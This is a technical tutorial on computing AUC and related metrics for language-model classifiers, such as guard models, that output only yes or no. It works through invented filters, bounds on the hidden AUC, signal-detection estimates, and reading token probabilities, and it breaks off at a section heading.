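# Measuring AUC for language-model classifiers that answer only yes or no

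## Background: labels, scores and the ROC curve

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, measures how well a classifier ranks one class of items above another. Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War, and psychologists and radiologists later adopted it. Machine-learning researchers now routinely use AUC to compare classifiers. Calculating AUC requires a graded score for each item, to rank the items from least to most suspect.

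Many classifiers built on language models are label-only classifiers, meaning that their visible output for each input is one of two labels, with no score. For example, a developer who wants to screen messages to a chatbot can write an instruction such as "Is the following message harmful? Answer yes or no" and paste in the message. If two messages both get a "yes", the output doesn't show which is more harmful.

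The problem often arises with guard models, which are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting guard models to a local linguistic setting, points out that conventional classifiers output a continuous confidence score, while guard models output a token, with the decision threshold already fixed. The same problem arises outside safety research. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) notes that a class label alone is enough for sorting articles but gives no way to adjust the threshold.

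### How a prompt becomes a label

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how to turn this into a classifier. They give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable one is the answer. They add that prompts work better when they list the permitted answers. One of their templates offers the choices (P) and (N) and ends with an open parenthesis, which strongly suggests that one of those two letters comes next.

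The model computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that sum to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the total. The model states its decision in one of two verdict tokens, "yes" or "no". The token score is the probability of the positive verdict token divided by the summed probability of both. For example, if "yes" gets a probability of 0.63 for a message and "no" gets 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 spread over thousands of other tokens, the token score is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

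The same score can be computed more directly from the logits. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds of a token score is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, about 0.85 in this case. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write the score as σ(z₊ − z₋), where z₊ and z₋ are the "yes" and "no" logits and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds back into a probability.

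The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so this message gets a "yes" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which would give "yes" in about 63 runs out of 100, "no" in 27 and something else in the other ten. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides all the logits by the temperature before applying softmax, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the token score of 0.70 becomes 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

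With greedy decoding, and provided that the most probable token is always a verdict token, the filter answers "yes" exactly when the token score is above 0.5. A tie at 0.5 could produce either answer. The label-only classifier therefore has a score and a threshold, but the user can't see them, and a "yes" from a score of 0.51 looks the same as a "yes" from 0.99. Gulati and Wunder (2026) had language models judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. In *Auditing the Judge*, they call the yes/no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the token score.

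### Filter A and its error rates

In this invented example, a developer runs a guard model, filter A, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. Its token score takes only five values, to keep the arithmetic simple. The three right-hand columns of the table show the results when the filter flags every item with that row's score or higher.

| Token score | Harmful items | Harmless items | TPR | FPR | Precision |
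|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, and equals one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

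TPR, FPR and precision all depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags an item. Greedy decoding sets the threshold at 0.5, between the scores 0.4 and 0.7. Filter A then flags 30 + 50 = 80 harmful items and 8 + 2 = 10 harmless ones, which gives a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.10 and a precision of 80/90, or 0.89. The pair (FPR, TPR) at one threshold is called an operating point, and filter A's operating point at 0.5 is (0.10, 0.80).

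### The ROC curve and two ways to get its area

A stricter threshold would miss more harm but raise fewer false alarms. The ROC curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical.

Filter A's ROC curve begins at (0, 0), where the threshold is so strict that the filter flags nothing. It climbs steeply to (0.02, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.80), flattens through (0.20, 0.90) and (0.40, 0.96), and runs almost flat to (1, 1), where the filter flags everything. A filter that guessed at random would have a curve along the diagonal, with an area of 0.5 under it. A perfect filter's curve would go straight up the left side and across the top, with an area of 1.

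When filter A's points are joined with straight lines, the area under the curve can be divided into five vertical slices. From left to right, their areas are 0.005, 0.052, 0.085, 0.186 and 0.588, which add up to an AUC of 0.916.

That number has a meaning apart from the geometry. Pick one harmful and one harmless item at random: AUC is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting one half. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which scores sentences for acceptability and not for harm, gives the definition as a sum over pairs. In the terms of a safety filter it reads:

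AUC = (pairs in which the harmful item scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (harmful items × harmless items)

Filter A's test set has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, and the count goes score by score.

| Score of the harmful item | Harmful items | Harmless items below | Harmless items tied | Credit per harmful item | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 50 | 98 | 2 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 94 | 2,820 |
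| 0.4 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 85 | 850 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 420 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 120 |

Of the 10,000 pairs, 8,760 are in the right order, 440 are in the wrong order and 800 are ties. The credits add up to 9,160, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.916 again.

The two methods agree because each slice under the curve is also a count of pairs. For example, the slice between FPR 0.10 and 0.20 has a width of 0.10, the share of harmless items that score exactly 0.4. The rectangle at the bottom of the slice is 0.80 high, the share of harmful items that score more than 0.4, so its area is the share of pairs in which the harmless item scores 0.4 and the harmful item scores higher. The triangle on top is half of a square with sides of 0.10. The square's area is the share of pairs tied at 0.4, so the triangle's area counts each tie as half a pair.

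Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists using data much like filter A's. A single reader had rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 51 abnormal patients with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The credits totaled 2,642, so the AUC was 0.893, exactly the area under the straight-line curve. The pairwise reading needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed in either group. Such assumptions were a concern at the time because most methods of fitting an ROC curve assumed two bell-shaped distributions.

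A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings under that bell-shaped assumption had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarseness of the rating scale, which has five grades where a yes/no answer has two. The reader gives the same grade to images that they might have told apart on a finer scale, and the half credit for ties doesn't fully make up for this.

They also give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited sample. For filter A, with 200 items, the standard error is about 0.02, so the third decimal of 0.916 is useful mainly for checking arithmetic.

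### Why the ranking matters and calibration does not

The pair count depends only on how the two scores in each pair compare. Applying any strictly increasing function g to every score therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, because if a is larger than b then g(a) is larger than g(b), and equal scores remain equal. Gulati and Wunder use the same property when they choose a fixed number of answers for human review, since the lowest-ranked answers are the same after any such transformation.

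AUC is therefore the same whether an evaluator uses token scores or their log-odds. Filter A's five scores have log-odds of about −3.89, −1.39, −0.41, 0.85 and 3.48, in the same order as before. Dividing them all by a temperature also keeps the order.

Calibration is a different property. Scores are calibrated if, for every score s, a fraction s of the items with that score are harmful. Filter A is fairly close to calibrated. Of the 38 items that score 0.7, 30 (79%) are harmful, and of the 52 that score 0.97, 50 (96%) are harmful. The gap between the score and the harmful fraction averages about 0.05 over all 200 items.

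Squaring every score changes the five values to 0.0004, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.94, and almost triples the average gap, to 0.14. The AUC is still 0.916 because the ranking of the items is unchanged. If the threshold stays at 0.5, however, 38 of the 200 items change label, because their scores fall from 0.7 to 0.49 and they now pass as harmless. The operating point moves from (0.10, 0.80) to (0.02, 0.50).

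Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Plaud and colleagues point out that a classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of an event can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. On filter A's test set, such a classifier would score every item 0.5, so every pair would be a tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

Papers on guard models often report a related measure, AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard and compares it with existing ones, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on AUPRC and on F1 at a threshold of 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It can be calculated from labels alone, and for filter A it is 0.84. Like AUC, AUPRC requires scores but depends only on their order.

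Unlike AUC, AUPRC depends on how common harmful items are. Filter A has an AUPRC of 0.89, computed by summing precision weighted by the gain in recall at each threshold. If the test set had 1,000 harmless items instead of 100, spread over the five scores in the same proportions, the AUPRC would drop to 0.54. The AUC would remain 0.916, because TPR is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from harmless ones. Both measures sum over thresholds that a deployer may never use. A deployer who can tolerate very few false alarms will care mostly about the far left of the ROC curve.

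### What an evaluator can see

Suppose filter A's results no longer include the token scores. The evaluator still knows which items are harmful and which ones the filter flagged. It flagged 80 of the harmful items and 10 of the harmless ones. Muschelli (2019) observes in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that when a yes/no predictor comes from a continuous score cut at a threshold, its TPR and FPR give one point on that score's ROC curve. Here that point is (0.10, 0.80). Without the scores, the evaluator can't compute the points at (0.02, 0.50), (0.20, 0.90) and (0.40, 0.96).

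If only the labels are visible, statistical software will still return an AUC, but it will differ from 0.916. Whether an evaluator can get closer to 0.916 depends on the kind of access available.

An evaluator who has only stored labels cannot collect more verdicts from the classifier. The labels may come from a spreadsheet of earlier test results, or from the logs of a filter that its vendor has since withdrawn. Anything the evaluator learns about the AUC must come from the counts 80 and 10.

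Even if each reply is still a single word, an evaluator who can query the model again can get more information by repeating the same item many times, rewording the question, or asking for a number instead of a verdict. Some providers also let the evaluator adjust the logits. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a temperature between 0 and 2, up to 128 answers per request, and a logit_bias setting that adds a constant between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. Adding a constant to the logit of "yes" shifts the hidden threshold, so the reply shows whether the token score exceeds a level the evaluator chose. Plaud and colleagues place this kind of access between full probabilities and labels alone.

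AUC is easiest to measure when the model's probabilities can be read. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can print the logits, compute token scores and count pairs as above. With a commercial interface, access to probabilities depends on the provider. OpenAI offers the log probabilities of up to 20 most likely tokens at each position, but warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

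Users have reported these limits on developer forums. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log probabilities. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that those two models returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Forum posts are weak evidence about any particular model, and providers change these settings often. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a newer model will expose the scores that an older one did, and may have to estimate the 0.916 from yes/no replies alone.

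## What labels alone say about AUC

An evaluator who has only filter A's labels can code each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and pass these to an AUC function as scores. The function returns 0.85, well below the 0.916 that the token scores give. That is the correct AUC for a ranking with only two levels, in which every flagged item ranks above every unflagged one and all other pairs are tied.

### Why the software returns balanced accuracy

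With scores of 0 and 1, only one threshold separates any items, so the ROC curve has one point between its two ends. Filter A's curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.80), and from there straight to (1, 1). The area under it consists of a triangle on the left, FPR × TPR / 2, and a trapezoid on the right, (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) / 2. In the sum, the two FPR × TPR terms cancel:

AUC from labels = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

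The area under the ROC curve computed from yes-or-no labels is balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and (1 − FPR). For filter A it is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85. According to *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, balanced accuracy in the two-class case is the area under the ROC curve "with binary predictions rather than scores".

Readers can also use the identity to check a published AUC. If the AUC equals the average of the reported TPR and (1 − FPR) to the last digit, it was probably computed from labels.

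An "AUC" computed from labels depends on the threshold, unlike one computed from scores. Suppose filter A's vendor makes it stricter, so that it flags only items that score 0.97. The operating point is then (0.02, 0.50), and the "AUC" from labels is 0.74. If the filter instead flags everything from 0.2 upward, the figure is 0.78. The model, its token scores and its true AUC of 0.916 are the same in both cases.

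### Whether a tie earns half a point

The value 0.85 also depends on the half credit for ties. In 80 × 90 = 7,200 of filter A's 10,000 pairs, the filter flagged the harmful item and passed the harmless one. In 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, it did the reverse. The other 2,600 pairs are ties, because the filter flagged both items (800 pairs) or passed both (1,800 pairs). Half credit for the ties adds 1,300 to the 7,200, which gives 8,500 out of 10,000, or 0.85.

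Descriptions of AUC often leave ties out. Muschelli quotes one from Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis, which mentions only the chance that the positive item ranks higher. If "higher" means strictly higher, ties earn nothing, and the AUC of a yes/no classifier is

strict AUC = TPR × (1 − FPR)

For filter A this is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

Muschelli shows the size of the difference with a small table of invented data.

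| | Outcome absent | Outcome present |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor says no | 52 | 35 |
| Predictor says yes | 32 | 50 |

The TPR is 50/85, or 0.588, and one minus the FPR is 52/84, or 0.619. Their average is 0.604 and their product is 0.364. A simulation that drew a million random pairs from the table gave the same two values to within 0.001. (One line of the worked example adds half of 102/169 as the credit for ties, which would give 0.666. The simulation and the software both confirm 0.604.)

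Muschelli then ran the table through common statistical software. Four R packages, scikit-learn and SAS all returned 0.604. In Stata, the command roctab gave 0.604, but rocreg, which also reports an area under the ROC curve, gave 0.364. One of the R packages, fbroc, printed 0.604 but by default drew a stepped curve with an area of 0.364. Muschelli's paper dates from 2019 and the programs may have changed since, but readers can check their own software by entering the table's four counts.

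Muschelli prefers the strict version for predictors that are two-valued by nature, because the sloping lines of the usual curve suggest that a user could choose any operating point along them, when the predictor offers only one. Muschelli also constructs a four-level predictor whose usual ROC curve nearly coincides with that of the yes/no predictor. Both have an AUC of 0.604, although the four-level predictor gives the user three thresholds instead of one. Counting only strict wins gives the four-level predictor 0.476 and the yes/no predictor 0.364.

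A good reply to the first argument is that a user can reach the points on the sloping lines by adding chance. Suppose a deployer blocks everything that filter A flags, then tosses a coin for each item that A passes and blocks it on heads. On average, this catches half of the 20 missed harmful items and blocks half of the 90 harmless ones. The resulting operating point is (0.55, 0.90), halfway along the line from (0.10, 0.80) to (1, 1). Few deployers would want to block harmless messages by coin toss, but the line does describe results that a deployer could get from the filter.

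The strict version also has an awkward scale. A filter that flags half of all items at random gets 0.25, and one that never flags anything gets 0. With half credit for ties, both get 0.5, as useless classifiers should. Muschelli acknowledges that the strict count can give values below 0.5 and may lose its connection to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which underlies much of the statistical theory of AUC. For most purposes, those are good reasons to keep the half credit. Muschelli also makes the more modest request that authors state how they treated ties, which takes only a sentence.

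### The same calculation for AUPRC

Software will compute AUPRC from labels too. Scikit-learn's average precision function uses the same step-wise sum as for token scores, but labels provide only two steps. The first takes recall from 0 to TPR, at the filter's own precision. The second takes recall from TPR to 1 by flagging everything, at a precision equal to the prevalence, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Therefore:

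AUPRC from labels = precision × recall + prevalence × (1 − recall)

For filter A this is 0.889 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.81, compared with 0.89 from the token scores. With 1,000 harmless items instead of 100, precision drops to 0.44 and prevalence to 0.09, and the formula gives 0.37, compared with 0.54 from the token scores.

Both results are too low, as they always will be for a filter like this one. If precision never rises as the threshold becomes laxer, then precision is at least the filter's own at the hidden thresholds stricter than the filter's, and at least the prevalence at the laxer ones. The formula uses these minimums in place of the actual precisions.

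Joining the points differently can make the area too large. According to scikit-learn's documentation, straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve give an overly optimistic area, and the library's general-purpose auc function draws such lines. That function returns 0.63 for filter A's labels on the larger test set. The same labels can therefore produce an "AUPRC" of 0.37 or 0.63, depending on which function the evaluator calls, while the actual value is 0.54.

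### How far the hidden AUC can be from 0.85

Labels do settle some pairs for good. If the filter flags everything above a threshold on a hidden score, then a flagged item must score higher than an unflagged one. The hidden score therefore also ranks the 7,200 pairs correctly and the 200 pairs incorrectly. Only the 2,600 ties are open. Let a be the AUC of the hidden score among flagged items only, and b its AUC among unflagged items only. Then filter A's AUC is

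AUC = 0.72 + 0.08a + 0.18b

because 8% of all pairs have both items flagged and 18% have both unflagged. The labels contain no information about a or b. Software that gives half credit for ties is in effect setting both to 0.5. Filter A's token scores actually have a = 0.71 and b = 0.77, which brings the total to 0.916.

If a and b can be anything from 0 to 1, AUC can be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. In general:

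TPR × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR)

The ROC curve shows the same limits. An evaluator knows only that the hidden curve passes through (0.10, 0.80) and never falls as FPR increases. At worst, it stays at zero until FPR reaches 0.10, then jumps to 0.80 and stays there until the end, giving an area of 0.72. At best, it starts at 0.80 and jumps to 1 just after the known point, giving an area of 0.98. According to Muschelli, Fawcett calls these two ways of resolving ties pessimistic and optimistic, and argues that without further information the curve should follow their average. The area under that average curve is 0.85, which again equals balanced accuracy.

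A second invented filter, B, gives each of the 200 items the same label as filter A, but its token score is 0.9 for everything it flags and 0.1 for everything else. Its AUC is 0.85, while filter A's is 0.916, so no formula that uses only labels can be right about both filters, however many items the evaluator tests. A hidden score with thousands of different values could also have an AUC of 0.85, as long as its ranking of items within the flagged group and within the unflagged group had nothing to do with harm.

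### Narrower limits if the curve is concave

The range from 0.72 to 0.98 includes some strange filters. An AUC near 0.72 would require the harmful items that the filter missed to score below nearly all the harmless ones. Evaluators can exclude such cases by assuming that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Filter A's curve has this shape.

A concave curve never dips below a straight line between two of its own points. The hidden curve must therefore lie on or above the lines from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.80) and from there to (1, 1). The area under those lines equals the balanced accuracy, 0.85, which is now the lower limit on AUC.

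Finding the upper limit takes one more step. At any point on a concave curve, one can draw a straight line that touches the curve there and has the whole curve on or below it. Call the slope of that line m. It cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the ROC square, and the curve cannot enter that triangle. The triangle has a height of 1 − TPR + m × FPR and a width equal to the height divided by m, so its area is

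(1 − TPR + m × FPR)² / (2m)

The slope that makes this as small as possible is m = (1 − TPR) / FPR, and the area is then 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR). For filter A the slope is 2. The line starts at (0, 0.60), passes through (0.10, 0.80) and reaches the top of the square at (0.20, 1), cutting off a triangle with an area of 0.04. So under concavity:

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR)

Filter A's limits are 0.85 and 0.96. Filter B sits exactly on the lower one.

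The upper formula holds only if FPR ≤ 0.5 ≤ TPR. Otherwise the best line would pass below (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are points on the curve. Safety filters can easily fail this condition, because a cautious vendor may accept low recall to avoid false alarms. When TPR is below 0.5, the best permitted line goes through the origin and the upper limit becomes 1 − FPR / (2 × TPR). If a filter catches 40% of harmful items and flags 2% of harmless ones, its AUC could be anything from 0.69 to 0.975, even if its curve is concave. The range is wide because most harmful items and nearly all harmless ones go unflagged, and the labels don't rank the items within that group.

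van den Hout (2003), in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, worked out limits for medical tests under both assumptions, along with the "minmax" estimate for each, which keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. That estimate is the midpoint of the limits. For filter A it is 0.85 if the curve need only rise, with a possible error of 0.13 either way, and 0.905 if the curve is concave, with a possible error of 0.055.

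Assuming concavity is reasonable for a filter on ordinary traffic, but risky on a test set full of adversarial prompts. *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity* (Zhang and Mueller, 2005) proves that the ROC curve is concave when the score ranks items by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the evidence is among harmful items than among harmless ones. A language model's token score is not guaranteed to rank items this way. For example, the 20 harmful items that filter A misses might all be attacks disguised so well that they score below every harmless message. Then b would be 0 and the AUC would be 0.78, below the floor of 0.85 that concavity implies.

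An evaluator may be able to defend an assumption weaker than concavity. *Sharp identification and finite-sample inference for AUC from binned data* (2026) considers scores that an analyst sees only as ordered bins, and a yes/no label amounts to two bins. In the paper's example, six age bins gave an AUC of 0.742 with half credit for ties, compared with a working threshold of 0.70. The question is how much information would have to be hidden inside the bins for the data to be compatible with a true AUC of 0.70 or less.

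The paper measures that hidden information by how much predictions improve when an analyst sees the score itself. It evaluates predictions by Brier risk, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. With only filter A's labels, the best predictions are 0.89 for flagged items and 0.18 for the others, which give a Brier risk of 0.126. With the token scores, the risk can fall to 0.108, a reduction of 14%. For filter B, the reduction is zero. An evaluator who can justify a maximum for this percentage can tighten the limits on AUC, but the justification has to come from outside the labels, perhaps from an earlier version of the same guard model.

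All of these limits also assume that TPR and FPR are exact. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, the standard errors are 0.04 for TPR, 0.03 for FPR and 0.025 for balanced accuracy. A larger test set would shrink those errors but would not narrow the gap between the limits of 0.85 and 0.96.

### Estimates from a single operating point

Psychologists faced this problem decades before guard models existed. In a typical memory experiment, people see words and say whether each was on an earlier list. This gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, equivalent to TPR and FPR, from which researchers wanted a single number for how well people could tell old words from new.

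The standard answer comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence, that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each class, and that both distributions have the same variance. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). With z for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and Φ for that distribution itself:

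d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Filter A has z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12 and the AUC, Φ(d′/√2), is about 0.933. The √2 appears because AUC compares two random items, and the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one. The model can hold even if the token scores aren't bell-shaped. Because AUC depends only on order, it's enough that some increasing transformation of the scores gives two normal distributions with equal variance.

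The AUC estimate changes if the variances differ. Harmful items plausibly vary more than harmless ones, since the category covers everything from bomb recipes to mild insults. If the standard deviation for harmless items is 0.6 times that for harmful ones, filter A's labels imply an AUC of 0.916 instead of 0.933. If the ratio is 1.5, meaning harmless items vary more, they imply 0.937. This range is small because of filter A's operating point. For the cautious filter at (0.02, 0.40), the equal-variance estimate is 0.90, and the same two ratios give 0.80 and 0.94.

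The estimate also depends on the shape of the distributions. *ROC curves and the areas under them for dichotomized tests* gives equations for estimating AUC from one pair of rates under either normal or logistic distributions. The logistic distribution is similar to the normal but has heavier tails. If both classes follow it with equal spread, the odds ratio, TPR / (1 − TPR) divided by FPR / (1 − FPR), determines the AUC. Filter A's odds ratio is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.923.

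The same paper notes that doctors often confirm a diagnosis more thoroughly in patients who tested positive, which can bias the measured rates and distort the ROC curve. Filter logs have the same problem if reviewers check flagged messages more often than unflagged ones. If they checked everything that filter A flagged but only a random half of what it passed, its operating point would appear to be (0.18, 0.89) instead of (0.10, 0.80).

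### A′ and A

Many psychologists wanted an estimate that didn't depend on normal distributions. In 1964 Irwin Pollack and Donald Norman proposed one based on geometry, later known as A′ ("A prime"). Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, explain its construction. Draw one line from (0, 0) through the operating point to the top of the square, and another from (1, 1) through the operating point to the left edge. A concave curve must pass above the two segments that join the operating point to the corners, and it can't go above the extended lines. That leaves two triangles, one on either side of the operating point, which the curve may or may not include. Pollack and Norman took the area that the curve must include and added half of the two triangles. The result is

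A′ = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR) × (1 + TPR − FPR) / (4 × TPR × (1 − FPR))

For filter A, the certain area is 0.85 and the triangles have areas of 0.039 and 0.088, so A′ is 0.913.

Researchers often interpreted A′ as the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible areas. It isn't quite that, because no concave curve can fill both triangles. A curve that did so would leave the operating point more steeply than it arrived. Filling both would give filter A an area of 0.976, but the true upper limit is 0.96. Zhang and Mueller supplied the correct midpoint, which they call A, after finding an error in an earlier attempt by W. D. Smith in 1995. The R code on the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR* page splits it into three cases:

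| Operating point | A |
|---|---|
| FPR ≤ 0.5 ≤ TPR | 3/4 + (TPR − FPR)/4 − FPR × (1 − TPR) |
| FPR ≤ TPR ≤ 0.5 | 3/4 + (TPR − FPR)/4 − FPR / (4 × TPR) |
| 0.5 < FPR ≤ TPR | 3/4 + (TPR − FPR)/4 − (1 − TPR) / (4 × (1 − FPR)) |

Filter A falls under the first case, with A = 0.905. This is also van den Hout's minmax estimate for a concave curve.

A′ became popular largely because people believed it made no assumptions. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles from 1970 to 1994 that cited Pollack and Norman's paper or one of two related papers, and examined a sample of 40. Of the 28 that applied these geometric measures to data, 25 justified the choice by calling the measures nonparametric or free of assumptions about distributions.

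Macmillan and Creelman showed that this was wrong by rewriting the formula:

A′ = 1/2 + 1/2 × balanced accuracy × (1 − 1 / odds ratio)

Any such formula implies a family of ROC curves, each made up of the operating points that give the same value of A′. For weak classifiers, these curves closely resemble those of two logistic distributions. For strong ones, the odds ratio is so large that the last factor is almost 1, and A′ becomes a rescaled balanced accuracy. The implied curves are then those of two rectangular distributions, in which every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Filter A, with an odds ratio of 36, is already close to this second case. Anyone who reads A′ as an AUC is therefore assuming distributions of these shapes, although Pollack and Norman did not set out to assume any.

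The midpoint A has a clearer justification because it follows from concavity and a decision to take the middle value. This choice limits the worst-case error, but it is not evidence that the hidden curve lies in the middle.

| Estimate from filter A's labels | Assumption about the hidden score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | No useful order within the flagged or unflagged group | 0.850 |
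| A | Concave curve, halfway between its limits | 0.905 |
| A′ | Concave curve, half of both triangles | 0.913 |
| Logistic model | Two logistic distributions with equal spread | 0.923 |
| Normal model | Two normal distributions with equal variance | 0.933 |

Filter A has an actual AUC of 0.916, and A′ gives the closest estimate. Filter B has an actual AUC of 0.85, which every method except balanced accuracy overestimates, the normal model by 0.08. The evaluator would see the same five estimates for both filters.

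A single operating point is not enough to determine which row to trust. The equal-variance normal model has one adjustable number, d′, which can always be set so that the curve passes exactly through that point, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the model. The same is true of the logistic model, and testing either one requires at least a second point. An evaluator with the token scores could compute d′ at each of filter A's four thresholds and get 2.05, 2.12, 2.12 and 2.00, while someone with only the labels could compute only the second value. The four values are nearly equal, as the model predicts, and most of the remaining gap between 0.933 and 0.916 comes from ties in the five-valued score.

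### What to call the number

Cantor and Kattan (2000), in *Determining the area under the ROC curve for a binary diagnostic test*, offer a simple calculation for what they call unbiased estimation of AUC, both for a binary test and for a continuous one that doctors use in a binary way. This is uncontroversial for a binary test. For a continuous test, an estimate can be unbiased for the AUC of the doctors' yes/no decisions, but no estimate from those decisions can be unbiased for the AUC of every score that might have produced them, as filters A and B show.

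Reporting a tie-corrected AUC is defensible if users receive only the labels. A company that buys filter A through an interface that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't use its internal ranking, so filters A and B are equally good for that company. Calling their shared value an AUC of 0.85 is mathematically correct, and there are established methods for calculating its standard error and testing significance.

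That figure can mislead readers when it appears in a table next to AUCs computed from scores, because they expect an AUC to be independent of the threshold and this one depends on it. For example, a third filter that catches 65% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is lower than filter A's, but its AUC under the normal model would be 0.97, which is higher than filter A's. The labels aren't enough to determine which filter ranks items better, yet a column headed "AUC" that reported balanced accuracy would put filter A first. If scores were available for filter A but not for filter B, the same column would show 0.916 and 0.85, and a reader couldn't tell whether filter B ranked items less well or was only missing its scores.

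Reporting 0.85 as balanced accuracy avoids this, and the number stays the same. TPR and FPR should appear beside it, because many different pairs have the same average and calculating the limits on AUC requires both. To compare a yes/no classifier with one that outputs scores, Muschelli suggests choosing the best threshold for the scores and comparing sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, filters A and B would be equal in this comparison, which is the right result for anyone who will only see their labels.

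## Reading the score behind the label: token probabilities and activations

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can tell filters A and B apart after one pass over the test set. The resulting AUC can be much higher than the AUC computed from labels. When Gulati and Wunder had the model Qwen2.5 7B judge answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.582 using its yes/no verdicts and 0.873 using the token scores behind them.

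### From an answer to a score

The evaluator should first fix the answer format by prompting for only "yes" or "no", so that the verdict comes at a known position. If the model tends to begin with "Sure" or "This message appears", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first position mean little. Some guard models already have a fixed format. Llama Guard, for example, writes "safe" or "unsafe" first and then lists the violated categories.

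The evaluator then runs the model up to the verdict position and stops. The probabilities for the next token are already available at that point, so the model doesn't need to generate any text.

The next step is to collect every token that spells each verdict. Vocabularies usually have separate tokens for capitalized words and for words with a space in front. For the message that scored 0.70 in the first example, the probabilities might look like this:

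| Token | "Yes" verdict | "No" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Capitalized | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Lower case with a leading space | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The sums take the place of the single probabilities in the token score:

token score = ΣP(yes tokens) / (ΣP(yes tokens) + ΣP(no tokens)) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

Dividing by P(yes) + P(no) matters because the share of probability that goes to other tokens varies from item to item. Suppose one message has P(yes) = 0.40 and P(no) = 0.15, and another has 0.45 and 0.50. The model flags the first and passes the second, but the raw probability of "yes" is higher for the second, so no threshold on it can reproduce both labels. The token scores are 0.73 and 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 does reproduce them.

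Finally, the evaluator sweeps the threshold over the token scores, as with filter A's five rows. A real test set may have hundreds of distinct scores.

### Checking that the curve belongs to the same classifier

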